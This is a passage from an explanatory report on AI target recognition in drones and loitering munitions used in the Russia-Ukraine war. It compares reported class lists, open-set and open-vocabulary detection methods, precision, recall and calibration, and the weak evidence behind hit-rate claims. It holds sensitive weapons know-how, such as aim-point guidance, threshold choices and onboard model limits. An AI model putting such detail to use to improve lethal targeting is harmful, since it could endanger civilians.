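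Its targets and training give some idea of what might be on the class list. Teslova (2026) reported in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* that Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, said the system had learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment. The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* mentions cargo trucks, fuel tankers, railway wagons and vessels among the targets of Ukraine's AI-enhanced drones. But these targets don't establish which classes the model has, since a model with a single class for vehicles could find both cargo trucks and fuel tankers, and an operator could pick a vessel by hand.

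Russian commentators have described the Hornet's software in very different ways. Yuri Knutov, a military expert, told the Russian outlet aif.ru that its memory holds images of military equipment and of an armed person in uniform. He claimed that it also holds images of buses, fire engines, ambulances and civilians, and that the drone attacks these when its battery is running out. He said that Russian forces had captured a Hornet and studied it, but he offered no evidence from the software, and no independent source has confirmed his claim.

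Even if Russian engineers did find such classes, this would not show that the drone attacks them. The model could have kept them from its pre-training on civilian images, or its makers could have included them so that it doesn't mistake a bus for a military truck. An investigator would also need the drone's target profile to find out what it attacks.

In Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer at a Russian drone centre, says the Hornet has preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition rather than "smart AI". This doesn't contradict Brown's account, because a detector trained before launch on a fixed list of classes is also preset, in the sense that it learns nothing new in flight.

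The accounts differ most on whether a person approves each strike. Brown says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, and AI then directs them on to military targets as they find them. The EurAsian Times (2026), a weaker source, reports that the drone requests an operator's clearance before it attacks. A source close to Perennial Autonomy, speaking about the company's smaller Bumblebee drone rather than the Hornet, told Janes (2026) that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection and that the operator chooses among targets the AI has identified. Whether a person approves each Hornet strike may depend on the drone's settings and on whether it still has a radio link.

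Some companies sell recognition software for other manufacturers to build into their weapons. Teledyne FLIR, an American maker of thermal cameras, sells Prism SKR for loitering munitions, cheap missiles and weapons that shoot down drones. The company claims in Defense Advancement that the software works with visible and thermal images and that its models draw on six million labels. That is more than twice as many as COCO has, but the company does not give the number of classes. Buyers can add their own target lists using a tool that generates synthetic images, so two weapons with Prism SKR could recognise quite different things.

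| System | Reported classes | Origin of the claim | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2017 | 38, including people, cars and types of building | US officials, in US Department of Defense; examples from UAS Vision | Analyst watches the video; no weapon involved |
| Saker Scout, 2023 | 64 types of military object | Probably the maker, relayed by The Decoder | Crew checks targets; a little-used mode attacks without approval |
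| Lancet, 2024 | Vehicle names such as 2S1 and Leopard 2 | Combat footage, interpreted by SOFX | Scout drone finds the target before the Lancet attacks |
| ZIR, 2024 | Infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, air defence, artillery, armoured vehicles, tanks | Maker, in Militarnyi | User can select among detected targets |
| Avengers Labs (training platform) | Tanks, artillery, air defence, infantry, drones | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | Ministry says an operator makes the final decision |
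| Hornet, 2026 | No list; trained on footage of Russian military equipment | Janes expert, quoted by Teslova | Sends the drone to an area; accounts of approval conflict |
| Prism SKR | No list; buyers can add their own targets | Maker, in Defense Advancement | Depends on the weapon |

### Coarse and fine classes

ZIR has one class for all tanks, whereas the Lancet's display apparently named a particular model. NAKA, a Russian neural network for drones, can supposedly also recognise specific vehicles, including the Leopard tank and the Bradley, an American infantry fighting vehicle, according to The EurAsian Times' *From US Abrams To German Leopards*. Saker's 64 types probably include particular models too, since it would be hard to name 64 broad kinds of military object.

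A fine class can help tell the two armies apart, but only for some vehicles. Ukraine received Leopard 2 tanks from Western countries and Russia did not, so in this war the label "Leopard 2" usually indicates a Ukrainian vehicle. The label "2S1" is much less useful because both armies have this Soviet-designed gun. A coarse class such as "tank" or "truck" doesn't identify the owner, so the user has to rely on the vehicle's location. A crew that sends a drone 100 kilometres behind Russian lines may assume that the military trucks there are Russian.

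Fine classes also allow a weapon to rank its targets, for example by choosing an air defence launcher over a truck. But telling similar vehicles apart requires a more detailed image. ZIR's developer gives a recognition range of 150 to 800 metres, depending on the type of target. An object at 800 metres appears less than a fifth as wide as it does at 150, so a weapon may classify it as a vehicle well before it can classify the type of vehicle. The Hornet's cameras can acquire a target from 300 to 500 metres on average, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*, which leaves a fast drone little time to refine its first classification.

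Some advertised targets are not object classes. ZALA's *Intelligence reconnaissance* claims that IRRA, on board its scout drones, instantly identifies priority targets such as a firing gun, a concentration of equipment or a camouflaged deployment point. A model can learn what a gun looks like from labelled pictures, but the software can identify the gun as firing only by detecting a flash, smoke or movement. It could find a concentration of equipment by counting vehicles that are close together. A deployment point has no standard appearance, and a person may well have to recognise it. ZALA does not explain how its system does any of this.

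### Whole objects and aim points

If a weapon steers towards the middle of the detector's rectangle, it hits the vehicle somewhere, which may be enough to destroy a car but not a tank. An *aim point* is the place on the object that the weapon tries to hit. To find one, the software needs more information than a class and a rectangle, such as which way the vehicle is facing and where the part to be hit lies on it.

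The Russian maker ZALA claims that IRRA guides the Lancet to a target's most vulnerable points, and the American company Teledyne FLIR lists "aim-point localization" among the functions of Prism SKR. Neither claim comes with an independent test.

CSIS found guidance in Ukraine to be less precise. The VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian guidance systems, takes a drone to a tank the pilot has picked but cannot guarantee a hit on a vulnerable part. If the radio link still works, the pilot can nudge the drone towards thinner armour during the final dive. Operators told CSIS they expect a hit within a "reasonable impact radius". CSIS gives ZIR's precision as roughly 90 centimetres, which is enough to hit a truck but not to choose reliably between parts less than a metre apart. These findings predate ZALA's claim of May 2026, and guidance has probably improved since.

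Ukraine raided several Russian military bases on 1 June 2025. According to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, agents reportedly smuggled dozens of small attack drones into Russia on trucks, and the attack destroyed or damaged as many as 41 aircraft, including bombers. A small drone carries only a small charge, so the damage it does to a large bomber depends heavily on the aim point. But the damage does not reveal whether a pilot or trained software chose that point, so the raid is poor evidence that fielded models have learned aim points.

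### Training images and updates

The Avengers team, which now belongs to the Ukrainian military's Delta battlefield information system, began in 2022 as a group of volunteers. According to CSIS, it first collected video of Russian columns from fixed cameras along main roads and labelled the vehicles. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, these images became much less useful, and the team had to start again with drone footage, in which vehicles appear at many sizes and angles. It wrote rules so that volunteers and companies would label images consistently. The ministry now says the collection has five million labelled frames, most of them from Delta.

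Ukraine has far more video than labels. The drone analyst David Hambling estimated that the country collected the equivalent of about 228 years of drone footage in 2024, according to Litnarovych. Five million labelled frames would last only about 56 hours at 25 frames per second. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so not every frame needs a label, but the comparison gives an idea of how much footage remains unlabelled. Labelling was also a bottleneck for Maven in 2017, when the US Department of Defense assigned a large group of analysts and engineers to clean up its data and hired a company to help with labelling.

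Approved companies can train models on selected parts of the Avengers collection inside a protected system, without access to sensitive data. A drone maker can ask for footage taken at a certain height or with a certain kind of camera, so that the training images resemble what its own drone will see. The team keeps a separate set of images for testing the models. The test images of a particular Russian tank show it in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and with an anti-drone net. More than 100 companies have access to another government collection, the Brave1 Dataroom, which includes thermal images. That platform concentrates on targets in the air, so the number of companies is weak evidence about weapons that attack vehicles or people.

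Companies also use other sources, including footage from their own operations and pictures from social media. CSIS describes ZIR's training data as open-source, while the system's developer told Militarnyi that the company had created a special database. Both may be true, since a company can build a database from public pictures. Foreign weapons are also likely to be trained on Ukrainian images. Ukraine has offered to share its drone footage with allies, including Britain, and Quantum Systems, a drone company based partly in Germany, told CSIS that it would train its recognition software on Ukrainian data.

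CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers retrain their models frequently as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, but does not say how often. Developers prefer small models trained on small sets of images, partly because they are quick to update. During Maven's first deployment, its team refined the software six times in about eight days. The team behind a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound needs about a week to record enough examples of a new type of drone, and then updates all the stations remotely. Pictures of a vehicle that rarely appears near the front may take much longer to collect.

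A munition in storage keeps its old model until someone installs a new one, so two drones of the same type can have different class lists. ZIR's eight names date from November 2024, and the company may have changed them many times since.

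## What the model does with an object that is not on its list

The camera will sooner or later show something that isn't on the class list, however long the list is. A list of military vehicles leaves out much of what is found on a country road, such as tractors, caravans and cement mixers. Most fielded recognition software seems to use *closed-set models*, which can output only the classes on their lists.

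A hypothetical classifier has three classes: truck, tank and car. An engineer gives it a picture of a tractor, which has large wheels, a cab and a bonnet, as many trucks do. The output layer produces raw scores of 3.0 for truck, 1.0 for tank and 0.5 for car. The softmax formula then converts these scores into shares that add up to 1 across the listed classes. It takes the exponential of each score, giving 20.09, 2.72 and 1.65, and divides each by their sum, about 24.5, to get 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07. The classifier therefore labels the tractor "truck" with a confidence score of 0.82.

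When the model labels a tractor "truck", the score means only that the picture fits "truck" much better than "tank" or "car". The model would also give a haystack one of these three labels. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would not prevent the tractor mistake. Adding "tractor" as a fourth class, with its own training pictures, probably would, but the model could still mislabel a combine harvester in the same way.

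*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained only on dogs and cats that is shown a fox, so no answer on its list is right. A dog in a raincoat is a different problem, because the right answer is on the list and only the appearance has changed. A good model should reject the fox and still recognise the dog. These aims conflict, because software that rejects everything unusual will also reject a truck under a tarpaulin.

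### Detectors that can stay silent

A detector can leave an object unlabelled. Many detectors convert each class's raw score separately, using 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so the results need not add up to 1. If a tractor's raw scores were −2 for truck, −4 for tank and −5 for car, softmax would still give "truck" a share of 0.84. The separate scores would be 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01, so at a threshold of 0.5 the software would report nothing.

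Other detectors keep softmax but add a "background" class, which can receive most of the total probability. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) points out that detectors explicitly learn not to detect unlisted objects, because these count as background in training. If unlabelled tractors appear often in the training pictures, the model will probably learn to ignore them.

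If tractors never appear in the training images, the model has not been trained to classify them as either trucks or background. It has learned to separate trucks from the backgrounds it was shown, perhaps fields, houses and trees. A tractor shares more features with the trucks than with the trees, so both kinds of detector can give it a high "truck" score. The score depends on the features that are present, and no training example has taught the model to lower it for this combination.

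If the detector doesn't report a tractor, the weapon can't choose it as a target, but the software also can't take it into account when deciding whether to attack something else. Suppose a target profile rules out attacks on a truck that stands beside a civilian vehicle. If the detector has treated a school bus as background, the software can't apply that rule to a truck beside the bus.

### Known classes, unknown classes and open space

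*Open-set recognition* methods let a model label an object "unknown". The known classes are those with labelled training examples, and the unknown classes are all others that may appear in use. Researchers have studied the problem under this name since 2013.

An early idea was *open-space risk*. If the features of a picture serve as coordinates, every picture becomes a point, and the training pictures of trucks form a cluster. An ordinary classifier divides the whole space among its classes, including vast regions where it has seen no examples. Those regions are the open space, and the risk is that the classifier gives a known label to anything that falls there. For example, a classifier that used only length, and had learned that vehicles over six metres are trucks, would call a 40-metre barn a truck. Drawing the boundary tightly around the known trucks lowers this risk but leaves more unusual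 trucks outside it.

The simplest way to reject an object is by its confidence score. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most popular method rejects any object that scores below the lowest confidence the classifier gave to examples of known classes. The invented tractor, at 0.82, would very likely be accepted as a known object.

Rejection by distance uses the features instead. The software stores the average features of each known class and measures how far a new object lies from the nearest average. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

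distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of features of the new object, μ is the average for a class, and Σ describes how much each feature varies among known objects and how the features vary together. A deviation adds more to the distance if known objects vary little in that direction. If trucks come in all lengths but nearly always have wheels of equal size, a tractor's large rear wheels add more to the distance than its short body does.

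A third method computes an *energy* from the raw scores. Lyu and Beksi (2026), in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*, give the formula:

energy = −ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Known objects should have low energy and unknown ones high energy. The tractor's raw scores of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5 give an energy of about −3.2. If a real truck has raw scores of 9.0, 7.0 and 6.5, softmax gives it the same confidence as the tractor, 0.82, because the differences between the scores are the same. But the truck's energy is about −9.2, so a limit of −6 would keep the truck and reject the tractor. This only works if tractors produce weaker raw scores than trucks. Lyu and Beksi use energy to sort pictures before people label them, where a mistake wastes some of the labelling budget.

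### How well rejection works

In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured how detectors handle objects of unknown classes. They trained several detectors on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 everyday classes such as horse, dog and television. They then tested these detectors on other pictures, after removing by hand any that contained a known class. One group of pictures had "near" unknowns, such as zebras, foxes and laptops, which resemble a known class, and another had "far" unknowns. For a third group, "farther", they used detectors trained on driving scenes. They set each rejection limit so that 95 per cent of known objects would pass.

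The table shows the results for YOLOv8, a fast detector, with rejection by softmax score on pictures from COCO. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the other two.

| Unknown objects | Labelled as a known class | Reported as unknown | No matching rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 32.3% | 11.0% | 56.7% |
| Far | 18.7% | 5.7% | 75.6% |
| Farther (driving scenes) | 4.6% | 1.0% | 94.4% |

The detector missed most of the unknown objects. When it did draw a matching rectangle, the rejection step rejected only about a quarter of the objects, whether they were near or far unknowns. The software mislabelled near unknowns more often mainly because the detector marked them more often. This suggests that a weapon is more likely to mistake a tractor than a haystack for a truck, even if its software rejects both equally well once it has marked them.

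The best method also depends on the detector. Switching from softmax scores to energy scores cut the share of near unknowns given a known label from 33.5 to 16.0 per cent with Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design, but raised it from 32.3 to 43.6 per cent with YOLOv8. A weapon maker therefore can't assume that a rejection method that worked in a published test will help on a different model.

In Lee, Park and Kang's *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026), a Faster R-CNN detector labels a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96. The paper's own distance method rejects this detection. It uses features from the end of the backbone, before the layers that serve only to separate the listed classes. Training does not require those later layers to preserve what distinguishes a giraffe from a horse if "giraffe" is not on the list.

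The method then ranks the distance only among known objects of similar size in the picture, and treats objects cut off by the edge of the frame separately. The giraffe got a rank of 0.002, meaning almost no comparable known object lay as far from the known classes, while a real horse got 0.92. Without this step, a single limit for all sizes rejected between 0.05 and 20 per cent of known objects on Pascal VOC, depending on the size group.

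Lee and colleagues compared the methods by setting each test's threshold so that 95 per cent of detections of known objects passed. With a detector trained on Pascal VOC and unknown objects from COCO, 72 per cent of detections of unknown objects also passed the softmax test, compared with 57 per cent for the energy test and 44 per cent for the new method. With a detector trained on driving scenes, the figures were 81, 60 and 24 per cent. The new method needs no further training and no second pass through the network, so it should add little work for a small computer. But it was weakest on the smallest objects in the Pascal VOC test, and a drone's targets are often small in the picture.

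These figures may also overstate how well the method works. In one of the four pairings of image sets, its score partly separated the two sets even on patches that contained no object, so some of its success probably came from the style of the photographs. Montoya and colleagues had already criticised the benchmark that Lee and colleagues used, having found people and other known objects among the supposedly unknown material. In one part of the benchmark, a detector had reported nothing in 59 per cent of the pictures, and a test that scores only detections leaves out the objects it missed.

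Unknown objects that look like a known class remain the hardest case. Lee and colleagues show a failure in which a zebra that resembles a horse also passes their test. Zhao and colleagues explain that when an unknown object's features fall inside the dense part of a known class, the classifier's confidence is high and the distance to that class is small, so neither measure leads the software to reject the object. They try to reduce the problem by making small random changes to the network's weights and measuring how much the answers vary, then passing doubtful cases to two further classifiers. They report better results than earlier methods on three public data sets, none of which consists of target images. They acknowledge that their measure of variation separates known from unknown objects less well when the classes overlap.

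Another approach is to train the detector on examples of unknown objects. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes* uses an image generator to add strange objects to street pictures, then fine-tunes the detector with one extra class for all of them. The detector can then mark unknown objects itself, without a separate test on the rectangles it has already drawn. This still relies on the added objects resembling the ones that appear later.

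None of these tests used drone footage of military vehicles. The pairs that a weapon's classifier has to distinguish, such as a tractor and a truck or an ambulance and an army van, are at least as similar as many of the "near" pairs, so it would be unwise to expect much better results with them.

### Classes given in words or pictures

An *open-vocabulary model* gets its classes at run time, when a person types in their names. Engineers train it on huge numbers of pictures with accompanying text, so that it converts both into lists of numbers. A picture of a lorry and the words "a photo of a lorry" should produce similar lists. The software converts each typed name into a list, compares it with the list for each region of the picture and picks the most similar name.

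Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, show that a vision-language model still encounters unknown objects, even if it has seen pictures of nearly everything, because it can choose only among the names on its current list. If the user types "truck", "tank" and "car", a tractor is still an unlisted object.

Researchers tested seven open-vocabulary detectors on 4,952 COCO pictures. In the first round, the detectors' list contained all 80 class names. In the second, the researchers removed the names of everything in each picture, so every detection had to be wrong. They then looked for a confidence threshold that would separate the correct detections in the first round from the errors in the second. A threshold that kept 95 per cent of the correct detections also let through so many errors that only 6 to 22 per cent of the remaining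 detections were correct.

Adding more names to the list did not fix this when Miller and colleagues tested six open-vocabulary classifiers. With longer lists of real objects, the classifiers became less accurate and worse at rejecting unknown ones. The researchers also tried adding 2,500 random strings of letters for unknown objects to match. For one classifier, this cut the errors on unlisted objects from 50,000 to about 23,000, but lowered accuracy on listed objects from 76.8 to 68.4 per cent.

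Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and faster and larger ones have appeared since. The newer ones still do badly on pictures taken from above unless they are trained further. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five models on 3,592 aerial and satellite pictures with 86,558 labelled objects in 80 classes. The best, OWLv2, found about a quarter of the objects, and 69 per cent of its detections were wrong. The test was hard because some class names overlapped, such as "vehicle" and "small car", and the models had learned mostly from pictures taken on the ground. Training on aerial pictures would probably improve the results a good deal.

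### Draper's system

Palladino and colleagues at Draper give the fullest public account of open-vocabulary target recognition, based on a system they built. A user without technical training can define a target just before use by writing a few descriptions, supplying a few sample pictures, or both. The team described one cluster bomb as looking like a long beer can with a cloth napkin at one end. Engineers can also replace the underlying model when a better one appears.

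The drone films the same object in several overlapping frames, so the software matches the rectangles from one frame to the next and averages their class scores. This improved the results slightly. Linking detections across missing frames made no difference.

Palladino and colleagues ran their runway test at an American air force base. A drone flew 8 to 10 metres above the otherwise empty runway and filmed 410 munitions of six types, in 21 layouts. The model had not been trained on any of these types. Its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of objects found, averaged 0.69 out of 1 across the six types.

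The system missed or misnamed most artillery shells, but every object it labelled as an artillery shell was one. It found 59 per cent of one type of cylindrical cluster bomb, but only 42 per cent of its labels for that type were right. It often confused this bomb with two other types that are also cylinders with something at the tail, and whose descriptions overlap with its own as much as their shapes do.

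Palladino and colleagues suggest that the system may outperform conventional detectors on rare targets, though they did not run a conventional detector on the same runways. They also show a photograph of a row of army trucks in which the system marked only the two medical ones. This is only one example, but it shows how much can depend on the user's description. An army could use a class for medical vehicles to spare them, but a careless or malicious user could use it to attack them.

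The main attraction for a weapon would be speed. If the enemy brings up a new vehicle, a crew could describe it or load a photograph the same day, without waiting for engineers to collect and label hundreds of pictures. But users could also easily specify things that a camera can't see. If a user types "enemy supply truck", the model will return similarity scores even if nothing in the picture shows whose truck it is.

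A model is harder to test when users can write their own classes. With a fixed list, a tester can collect pictures of every class, count the mistakes and find out which classes the model confuses. Those results remain useful as long as nobody changes the weights or the list. A class that a user writes an hour before launch has no test results, and results for six munitions on a runway are a poor guide to how the system would handle a lorry at the edge of a wood. Lawyers who review a new weapon face the same difficulty.

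Even for a tested class, a detector's results can change when the other names on the list change. In Tsourveloudis's comparison, the detector Grounding DINO found only 218 of the 86,558 objects when the list contained all 80 names. It found 3,409 when it searched for one class at a time, and only for classes that were in the picture. Adding "aerial view of" before each name raised the share of correct detections from 60 to 70 per cent to 93 per cent, but the detector found fewer objects. A tester would therefore have to check whole lists, in their exact wording. An army could limit its crews to lists it had already tested. This would restore most of the value of testing, but the crews would lose much of the flexibility to choose their own lists.

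### Whether such models fit on a munition

Draper describes its software as ready for use, but that claim does not cover small onboard computers. Palladino and colleagues say possible next steps for those computers are removing weights that contribute little and storing the rest with less precision.

The smallest open-vocabulary detectors should already fit on a munition's computer. YOLOE, one of the five that Tsourveloudis compared, has 26 million weights, not many more than the ResNet-50 backbone. At four bytes per weight, that is about 104 megabytes. The comparison lists speeds of 65 frames per second for YOLOE and 52 for YOLO-World, a similar detector. Both are fast enough for ordinary video, though these speeds were not measured on a munition's computer, which would probably be slower. The bigger obstacle is accuracy, since both detectors had F1 scores below 0.04 on the aerial pictures.

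OWLv2 did much better, scoring 0.28, but it has 428 million weights and processes only 8.5 frames per second. A drone flying at 30 metres per second would travel about 3.5 metres between results, and further with a weaker computer.

Some researchers want to add still larger models. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) propose using a detector to find objects and a large vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, to name them. They combine the two because vision-language models can recognise unfamiliar military vehicles but are poor at locating them in a scene. Running both on an expendable drone would be much harder than running a small detector alone.

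YOLO-World saves computing time by converting the class names into numbers beforehand and merging them into the detector's weights. A drone using it would not need to process text in flight. Its crew could choose a new list before every launch, but the model would be closed-set again once the drone was in the air.

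## How recognition errors are counted, and what field figures measure

Testers measure a detector's errors on pictures in which people have already marked every object. They compare the detector's rectangles with the marked ones, one class at a time. For the class "truck", a *true positive* is a detection that overlaps a marked truck by at least a set amount, often an intersection over union of 0.5. A *false positive* is any other "truck" detection, such as a rectangle that contains a tractor or fits a real truck too loosely. A *false negative* is a marked truck that the detector did not report. If the detector labels a tank "truck", the mistake counts as both a false positive for trucks and a false negative for tanks.

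Two ratios follow from these counts:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Either can be misleading alone. A detector that reported a tank on every patch of ground would find every tank, so its recall would be 100 per cent.

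The overlap rule penalises position errors more heavily for small objects. A rectangle 5 pixels too far to one side has an overlap of 0.78 with a truck of 40 by 20 pixels, but only 0.33 with an object of 10 by 10 pixels. For the smaller object, the test counts a false positive and a false negative, although a weapon steering towards that rectangle might well hit the object.

### What the threshold changes

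Suppose a test set contains four trucks and the detector reports five. The table lists the detections from highest to lowest confidence score. Each row gives the precision and recall if the software keeps that detection and all those above it.

| Confidence score | Right? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| 0.80 | No | 67% | 50% |
| 0.70 | Yes | 75% | 75% |
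| 0.55 | No | 60% | 75% |

At a threshold of 0.85, the software makes no false reports but misses two trucks. At 0.6, it finds a third truck but also reports something that isn't a truck. The software produced no detection for the fourth truck, so no threshold in this range will recover it.

*Average precision* condenses the whole list into one number. A simple version adds up the precision at each right detection and divides the sum by the number of real trucks, which here gives (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75) / 4, or about 0.69. *Mean average precision* is the average over all n classes:

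mean average precision = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + APₙ) / n

The usual COCO version also repeats the calculation for ten overlap limits, from 0.5 to 0.95, and averages the results.

Researchers use mean average precision to rank models, but it is a poor guide to how a weapon will behave because it covers many thresholds and a weapon runs at only one. The mean can also hide poor performance on one class. A model with average precisions of 0.9 for tanks, 0.9 for trucks and 0.3 for ambulances has a mean of 0.7. A user who relies on the ambulance class to avoid ambulances could not tell from that mean how poorly the model recognises them.

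### The same model on two roads

Precision also depends on what share of the vehicles in view are military. Suppose a drone's detector processes 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. Its recall for military vehicles is 95 per cent, and it mislabels 5 per cent of civilian vehicles as military. It therefore finds 19 of the 20 military vehicles and mislabels 49 of the 980 civilian ones. Only 19 of its 68 "military" detections are right, a precision of 28 per cent.

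Closer to the front, 500 of the 1,000 vehicles might be military. The same model then finds 475 of them and mislabels 25 civilian vehicles, so its precision is 95 per cent. The general formula is:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here r is the recall, f is the share of civilian vehicles that the model labels as military, and p is the *base rate*, the share of all vehicles that are military.

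In both places the model labels 950 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy. But no single accuracy figure can describe a weapon's error rate everywhere. A drone that attacked the first vehicle labelled "military" would hit a civilian one about seven times in ten on the mostly civilian road, and one time in twenty near the front.

To reach 95 per cent precision on the mostly civilian road with the same recall, the model could mislabel only one of the 980 civilian vehicles, or about 0.1 per cent. A higher threshold would mislabel fewer civilian vehicles but miss more military ones. If it cut recall to 70 per cent and the share of mislabelled civilian vehicles to 0.5 per cent, the model would find 14 military vehicles and mislabel about 5 civilian ones. Precision would rise to about 74 per cent, but the drone would miss six military vehicles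 instead of one. Limiting the search to a road that carries almost only military traffic may prevent more mistakes than using a better model.

False-positive rates are hard to interpret without knowing what the testers divided by. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, the Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by sound, but does not say what the figure is a percentage of. If 1.6 per cent of the alerts are false, air defence crews can trust nearly all of them. If 1.6 per cent of harmless sounds set off an alert, a network that picks up 10,000 cars, birds and voices a day will produce 160 false alerts.

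With video, testers can count errors per vehicle, per frame or per hour of flight. At 25 frames per second, a detector processes 90,000 frames an hour, so one false detection in every 1,000 frames would mean 90 an hour. Software can ignore many of these by waiting until an object has appeared in several frames in a row. This does less to prevent systematic mistakes, because a tractor that looks like a truck in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

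### Whether a confidence score can be trusted

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 detections that score 0.8 should be correct. Testers check this by grouping detections by score and comparing each group's average score with the share of its detections that are correct.

Suppose 200 detections score about 0.9 and 150 of them are right, while another 100 score about 0.6 and 55 of them are right. The model is overconfident by 15 percentage points in the high-scoring group and by 5 points in the other. Weighting these gaps by the size of each group gives the *expected calibration error*:

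(200/300) × 0.15 + (100/300) × 0.05 ≈ 0.12

Engineers can often reduce overconfidence after training by dividing all the raw scores by the same number, which they choose using a separate set of pictures. This lowers the confidence scores without changing which class scores highest.

A calibrated model can lose its calibration when the base rate changes. If every "military" detection in the road example scored 0.95, the scores would be accurate near the front, where 95 per cent of those detections are right, but far too high on the mostly civilian road, where only 28 per cent are. An army that chose its threshold using pictures from the front would accept far more risk on the mostly civilian road than it intended.

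Makers sometimes quote confidence as if it were accuracy. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, claims that the company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. He showed the reporter pictures of combat vehicles with a percentage above each one, reaching 90 per cent for some in the foreground and lower for those further away. These percentages appear to be confidence scores, and the article does not report how many labels were right or wrong.

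### Strike success in Ukraine

Most published figures from the war count hits. According to CSIS's 2025 paper, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. These numbers come from interviews rather than a controlled trial, though CSIS writes that several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them. That makes them more credible than one company's advertising, but people who make or use a system may well remember its successes better than its failures.

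The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. A rise from 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 multiplies the success rate by about 3.5 to 4, but a rise from 10 per cent to 70 multiplies it by seven. CSIS also reports, from interviews with operators, a success rate of only 10 to 15 per cent for most missions with small, cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live camera picture. Highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50 per cent, and a rate of 70 to 80 per cent is only about 1.4 to 2.7 times theirs.

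The paper attributes the gain to *last-mile navigation*, its term for lock-on during the final approach. Lock-on prevents many of the misses caused by a lost signal or by video that reaches the pilot two or three seconds late. But the pilot has already identified the target before lock-on takes over, so the guidance can work correctly and still steer the drone into a farmer's van that the pilot marked by mistake.

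Suppose pilots launch 100 drones and 90 get close enough for the pilot to mark a vehicle. The pilots mark 85 enemy vehicles and 5 civilian ones, and 75 of the drones hit the vehicle the pilot marked. The hit rate is 75 per cent of launches, while the pilots identified 94 per cent of the marked vehicles correctly. Someone who knew only the hit rate could not work out how many civilian vehicles the pilots had marked.

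Mechanical faults can also lower a hit rate. The German broadcaster DW relays a report in the newspaper Die Welt about the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing. Citing Ukrainian soldiers, Die Welt reported that many of the drones were not ready to fly or crashed soon after take-off in test deployments in 2025, and that the hit rate was low. Helsing disputes this and calls the first test results "encouraging". Even if the soldiers are right, crashes after take-off are not evidence of how well the recognition software works.

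Some units count hits per sortie. Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, which attacks Russian air defences with mid-range drones, scores a hit on every third sortie, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Every third sortie results in a hit* (2026). A sortie without a hit can still be useful. In the interview, the brigade says its drones' arrival often used to make air defence crews switch off their radars and move, which gave other weapons an opening.

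### The Fourth Law's figures

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes the TFL-1, a small module that steers a drone over roughly the last 500 metres after the pilot has picked the target. The company's figures for the module's effect vary. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, wrote that it makes FPV drones two to three times as effective, "from what we see from the fields", according to dev.ua's *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases*. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) and Litnarovych's *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone* give the figure as two to five times. In September 2025 Azhnyuk told UNITED24 Media that it was two to four times, as Litnarovych reported.

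None of these claims comes with a baseline, a number of flights or a definition of effectiveness. If the baseline is the 10 to 15 per cent success rate that operators described to CSIS, doubling it gives 20 to 30 per cent and a fivefold rise gives 50 to 75 per cent. Pilots who already succeed 30 per cent of the time cannot improve fivefold, because that would be a success rate of 150 per cent.

The company claims two to four times as many hits for 10 to 20 per cent more cost. DroneXL (2026) calculates that this would make each successful strike roughly 40 to 70 per cent cheaper. It cautions that the company's figures are not independent test data, although procurement offices base decisions on such calculations.

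Soldiers have given two counts that include the number of launches, which Velhan relays from the French newspaper Le Monde in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. In one unit's trial of the TFL-1, all of the first ten launches hit their targets, including some in places radio signals could not reach. A pilot in the Nemesis brigade, which bought 100 modules, said that roughly half of the first 20 combat strikes succeeded.

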